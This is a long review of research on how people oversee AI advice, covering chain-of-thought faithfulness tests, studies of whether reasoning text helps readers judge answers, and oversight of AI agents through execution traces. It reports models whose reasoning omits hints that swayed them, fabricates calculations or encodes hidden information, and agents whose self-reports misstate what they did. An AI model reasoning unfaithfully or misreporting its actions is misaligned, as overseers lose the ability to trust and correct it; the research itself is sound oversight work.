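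Presenting opposing arguments might protect people from a persuasive mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) designed a trial in which clinicians and medical students see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive case. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having several models with different sources argue over the hypotheses.

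### What it costs

This kind of support takes people more time and effort. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they received only a recommendation, and they were no more accurate. Users may not welcome the extra thinking. When Chang and colleagues asked five professionals how a tool should help them improve their reasoning, four wanted concrete actions and only one preferred questions. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where there is time to explore.

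A tool that only comments on a physician's hypotheses will not bring up melanoma if the physician never thinks of it. Miller's shortlist of likely diseases reduces this danger, but the model's choice of which diseases to leave out then becomes a less visible recommendation.

The largest drawback appears when the model is much better than the person. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no decisions the model would be right 90 times and the person 80 times, with independent errors. If the person decides first and then sees the model's answer, they will disagree 26 times, and the model will be right in 18 of those cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found that people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, the person gains about six correct decisions and loses between one and two, for a total of 84.5. This is better than the person alone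 but well short of the 90 from always following the model. Ma and colleagues accept that deliberation may be unnecessary when one side is very proficient.

That calculation assumes the model's errors are random, but at Hanover they would have been systematic. The software would have sent every Hamburg-bound flight to the same crowded airport, and a pilot who considered the traffic would have been right to overrule it each time.

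## Language models that write out their reasoning, 2022 to 2026

Language models seem to bring back a readable process like MYCIN's. Before they answer, many now set out a plan, try it and correct mistakes, all in ordinary sentences. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, call this output reasoning text, though it is better known as a chain of thought.

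A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running all the text so far, including its own words, through a fixed series of calculation layers. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more hard problems when prompted to work step by step. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", such as DeepSeek-R1, to do this by default, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

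Reasoning text comes before the answer and can influence it, which a post hoc explanation can't do. But unlike MYCIN's trace, it isn't a translation of the steps that ran. Training that rewards right answers favours text that leads to them, whether or not the text accurately describes the model's calculations, so its faithfulness needs testing. Even faithful text is useful to an operator only if it improves the operator's judgement, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

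### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the experimenter knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint as a reason.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that puts a cue to the answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answers followed a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the models followed these cues and never mentioned them in their explanations.

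Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so readers could not take length as a sign of completeness.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained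 little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, but this does not show that models became much more faithful within a year. Young's hints were blunter, the model may have changed, and the two studies probably counted acknowledgements differently. Scores also depend heavily on the method of judging. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when a language model judged whether the text treated the hint as a real reason, and 97.3% under a procedure that started by searching for phrases such as "professor believes". The rates can differ because a text can easily mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own work.

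The differences between hints are more useful to an operator than the overall rate. The acknowledgement rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. Operators will rarely paste in a stolen answer key, but they often mention which option they favour, and a model's earlier answers usually stay in the conversation. A captain who writes "I'm thinking of Pueblo" may get a long argument for Pueblo that doesn't give this remark as a reason.

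*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might lean towards an option because of the professor and still use several of the steps it writes down. The test shows that an account is incomplete, which is serious if the omitted reason is a bad one, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the text had any effect on the answer.

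### Cutting and corrupting the text

Experimenters can test whether the written reasoning affects a model's answer by changing it. Suppose a tank contains 600 litres and a pump adds 300 litres a minute for 20 minutes. A model writes "300 × 20 = 6,000" and then answers 6,600. The experimenter changes the 6,000 to 5,000 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 5,600, it was using the written figure. If it still answers 6,600, it probably did not need the text, although it may have corrected the mistake without writing that down. Experimenters can also cut the text short. If the answer stays the same without the later steps, it probably didn't depend on them.

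In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) made such changes to the reasoning that Claude models wrote. The answers depended on this reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. More capable models often depended on it less, presumably because they could do more of the work without writing it out. Better models may therefore not be easier to follow.

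*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information gets from the question to the answer. Reasoning is faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the question into the written text and then into the answer, and unfaithful when some of it goes directly from the question to the answer. Unfaithful text may still be correct, and may even match the answer every time, without having produced it.

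### A sum done two ways

Researchers can also examine a model's computation directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. If the sum is between 88 and 97, for example, and ends in 5, it must be 95. When a user asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

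Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating what people write, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The explanation describes a valid method and gives the right answer, so a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. The user asked for the method after the model had answered, so this example doesn't show that text written before an answer differs as much from the computation.

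In other examples from the same work, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When another required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that would lead to it. An operator reading that text would see an ordinary derivation from problem to answer.

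The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so failing to find a calculation doesn't prove there was none. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments in full, all of them on a model that was small even then. A less demanding approach is to train a simple detector to read the model's likely answer from its internal activity while the model is still writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites one such study, "Reasoning Theater", which found models that had settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning.

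### When the model needs the text

All of these failures are easiest to produce on questions the model can answer without writing anything down. It can add 36 and 59 in one pass through its layers, but a problem with forty steps, each depending on the one before, may need more than one pass.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that models did not use their deeper layers more for harder problems. They applied much the same fixed amount of processing per token to every problem, and did not break problems into parts and combine the results internally. Writing out steps gets around this limit. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) explains that each token a model writes becomes part of what it reads next, which gives it extra rounds of computation and a place to store intermediate results. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out steps, then those steps must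 be part of how it reaches the answer.

This is the best argument for reading the text, and it applies to the long, difficult tasks where operators most need help. Readers may still not understand which parts of the text matter. *Understanding LLM Failures* points out that later computation may ignore some of what the model has written. Extra tokens can also help just by providing more computation. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) cites theoretical work in which even meaningless padding tokens make a model more powerful. But Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning text and found evidence against it, which suggests that the content contributed. Even so, the content may not mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young cites, showed that models can encode hidden information in ordinary-looking reasoning text.

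The operator cannot tell from the screen whether the model needed its written reasoning to solve a particular problem, and next year's model may not need it.

### Guessing which step mattered

Levy and colleagues tested whether readers can tell how a model used its own text. They removed one sentence at a time from reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 and had the model write the next part again. If the meaning of a later sentence changed, they counted it as dependent on the removed one. Eighty university graduates then tried to pick which of four candidate sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

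In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters". The earlier sentence that mattered for this step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing another earlier sentence, which restates the problem and includes the 60 metres, made no difference, though most people would probably trace the step to it.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the original question still included the 60 metres and the model could answer without the restatement. The texts were also about simple school problems that the models always got right, so readers could misjudge what had prompted a sentence and still check the arithmetic. But they could not reliably say why the model had written one thing and not another, so it is risky to assume that correcting a particular sentence would have changed the answer.

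### Accepting right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how reasoning text affects people who mostly can't solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to physics, chemistry and maths problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the group averages.

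| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

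Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw the full reasoning text accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their sensitivity was at least as high as that of any other group. The students who chose vehicles with the fuller display showed the same pattern.

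The arguments for and against still look like the better choice for an operator whose main job is to stop errors, since people who saw them accepted 46.9% of wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that is about seven fewer mistakes than with the answer alone, and the main text reports no significance tests. All five groups accepted close to half of the wrong answers or more.

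Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning text helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. However, their judgements were correct more often when they found the text unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). A confusing or rambling text may have been a useful warning. Participants rated the one-sided arguments most helpful, although a different model had written these and they contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had worked.

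People who can solve a problem themselves have less to gain from seeing a model's reasoning. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, gave 19 students answers to competition maths problems at a level they could handle. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the model's reasoning and 80.9% with it. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so the reasoning probably had little effect.

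Written reasoning can also help people find a mistake when they are looking for one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in reasoning written by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step text, people picked the right step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the sound texts. With text that stated a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 19.2% of the sound texts, yet this format was the most popular overall. These rates come from small samples, with perhaps two false alarms for the plain text and five for the text with a plan. The texts were also only about four steps long, so the study is limited evidence about the reasoning that current models write on hard problems.

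### Agreement when the person knows more

Acceptance matters most when the operator has information that the machine lacks, as the captain did about the sick passenger. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people decide whether to hire invented job candidates, first alone and then with advice from a language model. For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, people also had a personality rating, the most important factor, and the experimenters told them the AI did not have it.

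| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, person knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People used what they knew, but they used it less when they could read the AI's reasoning, even if they had decided for themselves first. Part of the smaller gain may come from a higher starting point, because reasoning slightly improved accuracy while both sides had the same information. The rise in agreement from 77.3% to over 81% is harder to explain, because the reasoning could not have told people anything about the candidate's personality and so gave them no grounds for setting that rating aside.

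The experimenters had a model rewrite the raw reasoning into a streamlined version that led to the recommendation, and participants read that version. It is closer to what commercial chatbots display. The raw text, with its hesitations and abandoned attempts, might have been less persuasive.

### Confidence, time and length

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest separate figures for confidence and time. Its experiment used a one-paragraph explanation of the answer instead of reasoning text. The 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

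| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Minutes per question when the AI was right | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Minutes per question when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 |

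(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the experimenters had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

People's confidence rose by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so it didn't help them decide which answers to check. The explanation had no significant effect on how long they took. Links to sources prevented more errors than the explanation did. With links and no explanation, people accepted 68.2% of the wrong answers and spent 1.39 minutes on them, half a minute longer than with the answer alone. Adding an explanation to the links raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 76.9%.

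Confidence can rise even if the decision does not change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found a large benefit from explanations on law school questions. In the same paper, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy improved when they saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which was either a heatmap or an account written by a language model.

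Most reasoning text takes much longer to read than a one-paragraph explanation. In Young's tests, the median text ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading the reasoning for one multiple-choice question would take about two and a half to twelve minutes, and a pilot choosing an airport does not have twelve minutes. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that addresses this problem by marking suspect steps and drawing the links between them. In one case with 97 reasoning steps, a user without expertise in AI could follow the links from the wrong answer back to the step where the error began. However, the tool's marks are also advice that someone has to trust.

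In the hiring experiment, agreement was about the same whether people read the extensive version, which gave three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation, or the brief version, which gave only the first. If a few sentences are enough to win people's agreement, shortening the text saves reading time but doesn't make readers more critical.

### Summaries in place of the text

Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning text. Summarizing adds another chance for the account to differ from the computation. The reasoning text may leave out a reason for the answer, and the summary may leave out a reason that the text included. A reader then can't tell what the editing removed, which was also a weakness of the reconstructed explanations of the expert-system era.

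In Young's results, a rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. These were the models' own answers, not summaries of their reasoning. Still, a user who sees only an answer that leaves out the hint would not learn that the hint had influenced it.

In the exam experiment, people who saw the summary lost much of the full text's benefit on right answers, and their slight improvement on wrong answers could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a summary reads smoothly even when the reasoning didn't, because summarizing tends to cut first the false starts that might have put a reader on guard.

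### Wrong reasoning that reads well

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to look for errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations, each shown as a picture with a short description. Each person read one text. Some texts were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

| Text | Readers who reported an error |
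|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Important step left out | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing the text with the picture. To notice an omission, they have to think of something that isn't there. Omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models. The missing hospitals in the Pueblo example and the crowded airport at Hanover were both omissions. A display that listed the process more fully would not necessarily have made either easier to think of.

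A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "clearly", reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40%. It had no measurable effect on how much they agreed with the model or trusted it. The experiment had no group that saw only the verdict, so it can't show whether people would have judged the situations better without the reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to compare seven models and found that errors by the more accurate ones tended to be harder to spot from the accompanying reasoning. Developers often train a model on which of two answers people or other models rate as better, and this may contribute to the problem. Before this training, one small model's reasoning helped the judges catch 72% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had accepted without seeing it. Afterwards, they caught 60%, probably because the training had polished the reasoning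 behind wrong answers as well as right ones. Rewording the reasoning did not help the judges, but adding information from outside it did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

### What an operator can infer

Faithfulness and checkability are separate properties, and both affect what an operator can infer from a reasoning text. A step is checkable if the reader can find out independently whether it is true, for example by redoing a sum or looking up the weather report.

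| | The reader can check the steps | The reader can't check the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **The text is faithful** | A false step is a good reason to doubt the answer. If the steps are true and complete, the answer is sound. | The text shows what the model relied on, so the reader may notice a missing or outdated input. It doesn't show whether the reasoning is right. |
| **The text is not faithful** | True steps can still prove the answer, as a valid path proves that a maze has a way through. A false step discredits the argument, but the model may have reached the answer some other way. | The text gives no reliable grounds for accepting or rejecting the answer, however convincing it is. |

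For a single decision, being able to check the steps usually matters more than faithfulness, as Fok and Weld's verifiability argument implies. Faithfulness matters more when the operator wants to predict what the model will do next time or find out whether something improper influenced it. For example, checking the steps can't reveal that the model chose an airport because the captain had mentioned it first.

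Operators seldom know whether the reasoning text they are reading is faithful, but they can sometimes run a crude version of the corruption test. Suppose a language model recommends Pueblo and its reasoning text rules out Colorado Springs because of the crosswind. The captain sees from the latest report that the wind is back within limits, enters the new figure and asks again without mentioning a preferred airport. If the recommendation changes to Colorado Springs, the wind probably mattered. If the model still recommends Pueblo but gives a different reason, the captain should be wary of both reasons and compare the two airports directly.

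## AI agents and the record of what they did, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Unlike a chatbot that only gives advice, it can book the wrong hotel or overwrite a file before anyone reads its reasoning. The person who assigned the task has to judge what the agent did as well as what it produced, so most agent software keeps an execution trace, a record of the agent's plans, tool calls, intermediate results and outputs.

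### Events and accounts of events

The software around the model records some entries in a trace, including each tool call, the data it returned and any change to a file. The model writes other entries, such as plans, stated reasons and summaries, and these can be as unfaithful as any other reasoning text.

Suppose someone asks an agent to add a file of 12 customer reviews to a spreadsheet, leaving out any that are already there. Five of the 12 are duplicates. An invented trace might look like this:

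| Entry | Source | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll read the sheet, remove duplicates and add the rest" | Model | The stated plan |
| Read 40 rows from the sheet | Logged event | The agent fetched the existing reviews |
| "Duplicates removed" | Model | Nothing certain |
| Wrote 12 rows to the sheet | Logged event | The agent added the duplicates too |
| "I've added the new reviews" | Model | Nothing certain |

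The model's three entries read as though it did the job properly. A reader can spot the mistake only from the 12 rows, and has to know that some of the reviews were duplicates. The reader also can't tell from the log whether the model used the 40 rows it fetched.

Agents that operate a web browser often display a list of actions next to screenshots, but the list may be the model's own description of what it did rather than a log. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had eight people supervise existing agents, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the screenshot. In one case, the list read "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), a participant believed a line reporting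 that three items had gone into a restaurant's shopping cart, when the browser showed two. The state of the page after a click is better evidence of what happened than the agent's description of the click.

### Plans, reruns, summaries and scores

Designers have tried several ways to make an agent's run easier to follow and correct. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a browsing agent that lets the user edit its plan before it begins. The user can also take over the browser at any point and must approve actions that can't be undone. This gives the user some of the directability that Christoffersen and Woods asked for, although approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

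*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for developers whose agents work by sending each other messages. A developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the system again from there. If a failure disappears after the edit, the original message probably contributed to it. One rerun isn't conclusive, because a model may respond differently the second time even without an edit.

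In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) organise a long trace into layers, so that a developer can look at the plan and its status first and open individual actions when something seems wrong. They report that developers found and diagnosed failures more effectively and quickly with these layers. But developers who are debugging usually know that something has failed, while ordinary users often don't.

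Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, take a different approach with what they call Filtered Decision Logs. Their display ranks the sources an agent consulted by how strongly each seems to have shaped the answer. Separate software calculates the scores, so the ranking doesn't depend on the model's account of itself:

score = 0.4 × similarity to the answer + 0.3 × average similarity to the reasoning steps + 0.2 × share of reasoning steps that are clearly similar + 0.1 × directness

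Similarity here means how close two texts are in meaning, as measured by a language-processing program. A source linked to more reasoning steps has lower directness. If there are no such steps to compare, the formula weights similarity to the answer at 0.8 and directness at 0.2.

In one demonstration, an agent advised a fictional mathematics student to become a policy analyst. The student's social media profile scored highest of five sources, at 0.74. The score weighted the profile's similarity to the answer (0.68) by 0.8 and its directness (1) by 0.2. When the user excluded the profile and ran the agent again, it recommended becoming a data scientist instead.

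Anbalagan and colleagues say that the scores are not causal. A weather report might lead an agent to rule out a hotel but get a low score because nothing from the report appears in the answer. In their investment example, the four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70, which seems too close to support their conclusion that the agent had weighted the company's finances over the news. They also checked the rankings by removing sources, and in all three demonstrations, removing the top source changed the answer more than removing the bottom one. This is encouraging, but it is only three comparisons, and a user learns more from rerunning the agent without a source than from that source's score.

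### How developers check their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at work. The developers did some of their oversight before a run: they restricted what the agent could touch, agreed a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and most never set out to read its reasoning as it appeared. They noticed trouble from rough signs such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

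Most of the checking the developers described came after the agents had written the code. Some read every line that was going into an existing product. But many relied on shortcuts, because the agents produced a lot of code, it was harder to follow than code the developers had written themselves, and each correction could change other parts of it, so they had to read it again.

| Shortcut | When it is likely to fail |
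|---|---|
| Check the plan and assume the agent followed it | The agent departed from the plan |
| Accept the code if it passes the tests | The tests don't cover the faulty case |
| Skim the output, the reasons and the summary of changes | The mistake is small and the summary reads well |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar technology | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

The right-hand column is an inference, since the interviews didn't measure how often each shortcut failed. The last shortcut is the most worrying. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

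Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That view is fair for a prototype nobody depends on, but harder to accept for code that handles payments. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, so they risked little by not watching. People who give agents longer tasks may behave differently.

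### What a long trace costs the reader

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once, including calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers to that task were wrong. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants described the trace as wordy, repetitive and hard to resume reading after doing something else.

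The second study compared three kinds of summary as possible remedies. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" version listed the requirements for the answer, ticked off those the agent had met, and stated the assumptions it had made.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right |
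|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Participants caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the summary that showed the most of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The agent may well have gone to the right website, opened the right page and misread it, and a flowchart would make all three steps look sensible. However, each summary came with different tasks, so harder questions may explain some of the gap.

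In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with one that linked the specification to the full trace. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from accepting more right answers. Participants accepted 22 of 24 right answers with the ordinary display and all 24 with the new one, and they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

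The new display helped people who spotted an error do so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The green ticks may have contributed, because they looked like the results of an inspection. The researchers had prepared them from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick.

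### A graph of the finished run

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, also drew the process as a diagram, but with better results. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns a completed run into a graph of the kind people use in office automation tools, with a box for each operation and lines showing where its data goes. The user can open a box to see what went in and what came out, change its settings and run it again. The translation has three stages:

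1. **Grounding.** The program matches the relevant tool calls in the trace to known types of operation, such as listing the files in a folder, and keeps an example of the data each one returned.
2. **Generation.** A language model reads the user's prompt, the trace and the matched operations. It writes a compact description of how they fit together, for example that the list of files from one operation is the input to the next.
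3. **Compilation.** Software converts the description into boxes and lines, and checks that every operation it refers to exists and that the outputs fit the inputs they feed. If a check fails, the model gets one more attempt.

Because of the second stage, the graph is partly another model-written account of the run. Grounding ties the boxes to tools the agent used, and compilation catches broken connections, but a connection can be valid without matching what happened in the run. The reconstructed explanations of the expert-system era had a more severe form of this problem. Wu and colleagues refined and validated the program on the tasks in their study, so the participants presumably saw accurate graphs, but users with other tasks might not.

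The study had 20 participants, all regular users of AI agents. In each session, they read a workplace scenario and watched a replay of a recorded run, so everyone with the same task saw the same error. In some sessions they had an ordinary chat display with the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final output. In others they could also open the graph. They then judged whether the agent had completed the task successfully.

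| Task | What went wrong | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen CVs for a job that required a candidate based in Europe | The agent took a fictional place for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Send relevant news articles to a chat channel and the rest to a spreadsheet | The prompt mixed up the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Save a list of books, plus separate fiction and non-fiction lists | The prompt left out the non-fiction list | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
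| Add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The difference was statistically significant after controlling for task and participant (p < 0.05). It was largest where the error changed the shape of the graph. The books task called for three lists, but the graph had branches leading to only two. One participant said, "There should be a third branch." Park and colleagues found that readers of plain reasoning text often miss an omitted step. Here the graph made the omission visible, at least to someone who knew from the scenario to expect three lists.

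The fictional place in the CV left no such gap, because a run that screened the candidates correctly would have produced a graph with the same boxes and lines. Participants could catch the mistake only by reading the CV and doubting the place name. The graph for the customer reviews showed that nothing connected the old reviews to the step that added new ones, but a missing line is easier to overlook than a missing branch, and four of six participants overlooked it.

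This probably also explains why Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' flowchart did so badly. A diagram shows whether the agent took the right steps in the right order, but many of the Magentic-UI errors happened within a step, such as estimating a price or not scrolling down a page. A captain looking at a graph of the Pueblo recommendation could see that no step looked up hospitals, but the graph would look normal if a step had returned the wrong hospital.

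Wu and colleagues also coded what participants did before they answered. They defined cross-checking as comparing one source with another, such as the prompt with the spreadsheet.

| What the participant checked | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the researchers could observe | 0 of 3 | |
| Output only | 1 of 10 | |
| Graph only | | 0 of 2 |
| Output and graph, without comparing sources | | 4 of 8 |
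| Output with cross-checks, plus the graph where available | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

The graph did not help in the two sessions where participants looked at nothing else. Cross-checking worked fairly well even without a graph. In 10 of the 23 sessions without the graph, participants checked only the output, so much of the graph's benefit may have come from getting people to look beyond it. One participant wrongly approved the CV screening after counting three CVs in the folder and three rows in the sheet. But participants chose how to check, so those who succeeded may have been more careful or had easier tasks.

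A more serious limit is that every run contained an error, so a participant who always answered "it failed" would have got a perfect score. The study therefore couldn't measure false alarms, or show whether the graph made people better at telling failed runs from successful ones or only more suspicious. Other results suggest that it didn't only make them more suspicious. Participants recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78% without it, and correctly answered 82% of questions about the process with it and 57% without it. The sample was also young (18 to 32) and small, and each figure for a single task is based on five or six sessions.

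Participants then did a related task, either by editing the graph or by writing a new prompt with the old one for reference. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with the prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine preferred the graph, six preferred the prompt and five thought it depended on the job. Several liked being able to test one changed step before running everything again, which a prompt doesn't allow.

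### When to stop and ask

If a user reviews an agent's work only after the run, the agent may already have paid for the wrong tickets. Asking for approval at every step would prevent that, but then the agent would save the user little work. Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem. Their model adds up the time a user spends confirming that the work is right, finding the first mistake if it isn't, and waiting for the agent to redo everything from there. It then selects the checkpoints that minimize the expected total.

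A simplified version shows what matters. Suppose that one mistake spoils every later step, that the user always recognises a mistake at a checkpoint, and that there is a final check in any case. Ignoring the time spent looking for the mistake, an extra checkpoint saves time if

time to check < chance of a mistake so far × time the remaining steps take

Suppose an agent runs ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the user spends 15 seconds checking its work after the fifth. Catching a mistake at that point saves the 100 seconds the remaining steps would take. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance of a mistake in the first five is 41%, so the check saves 41 seconds on average and is worth making. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance is about 5%, so the 15-second check saves only about five seconds on average.

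Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. It saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower when the mistake came late. The scheduled checks were preferred by 81% of participants.

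People may not be good at choosing these moments themselves. Participants considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few checks, although agents often got it wrong. People also sometimes miss mistakes when asked to look for them. In the earlier study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials.

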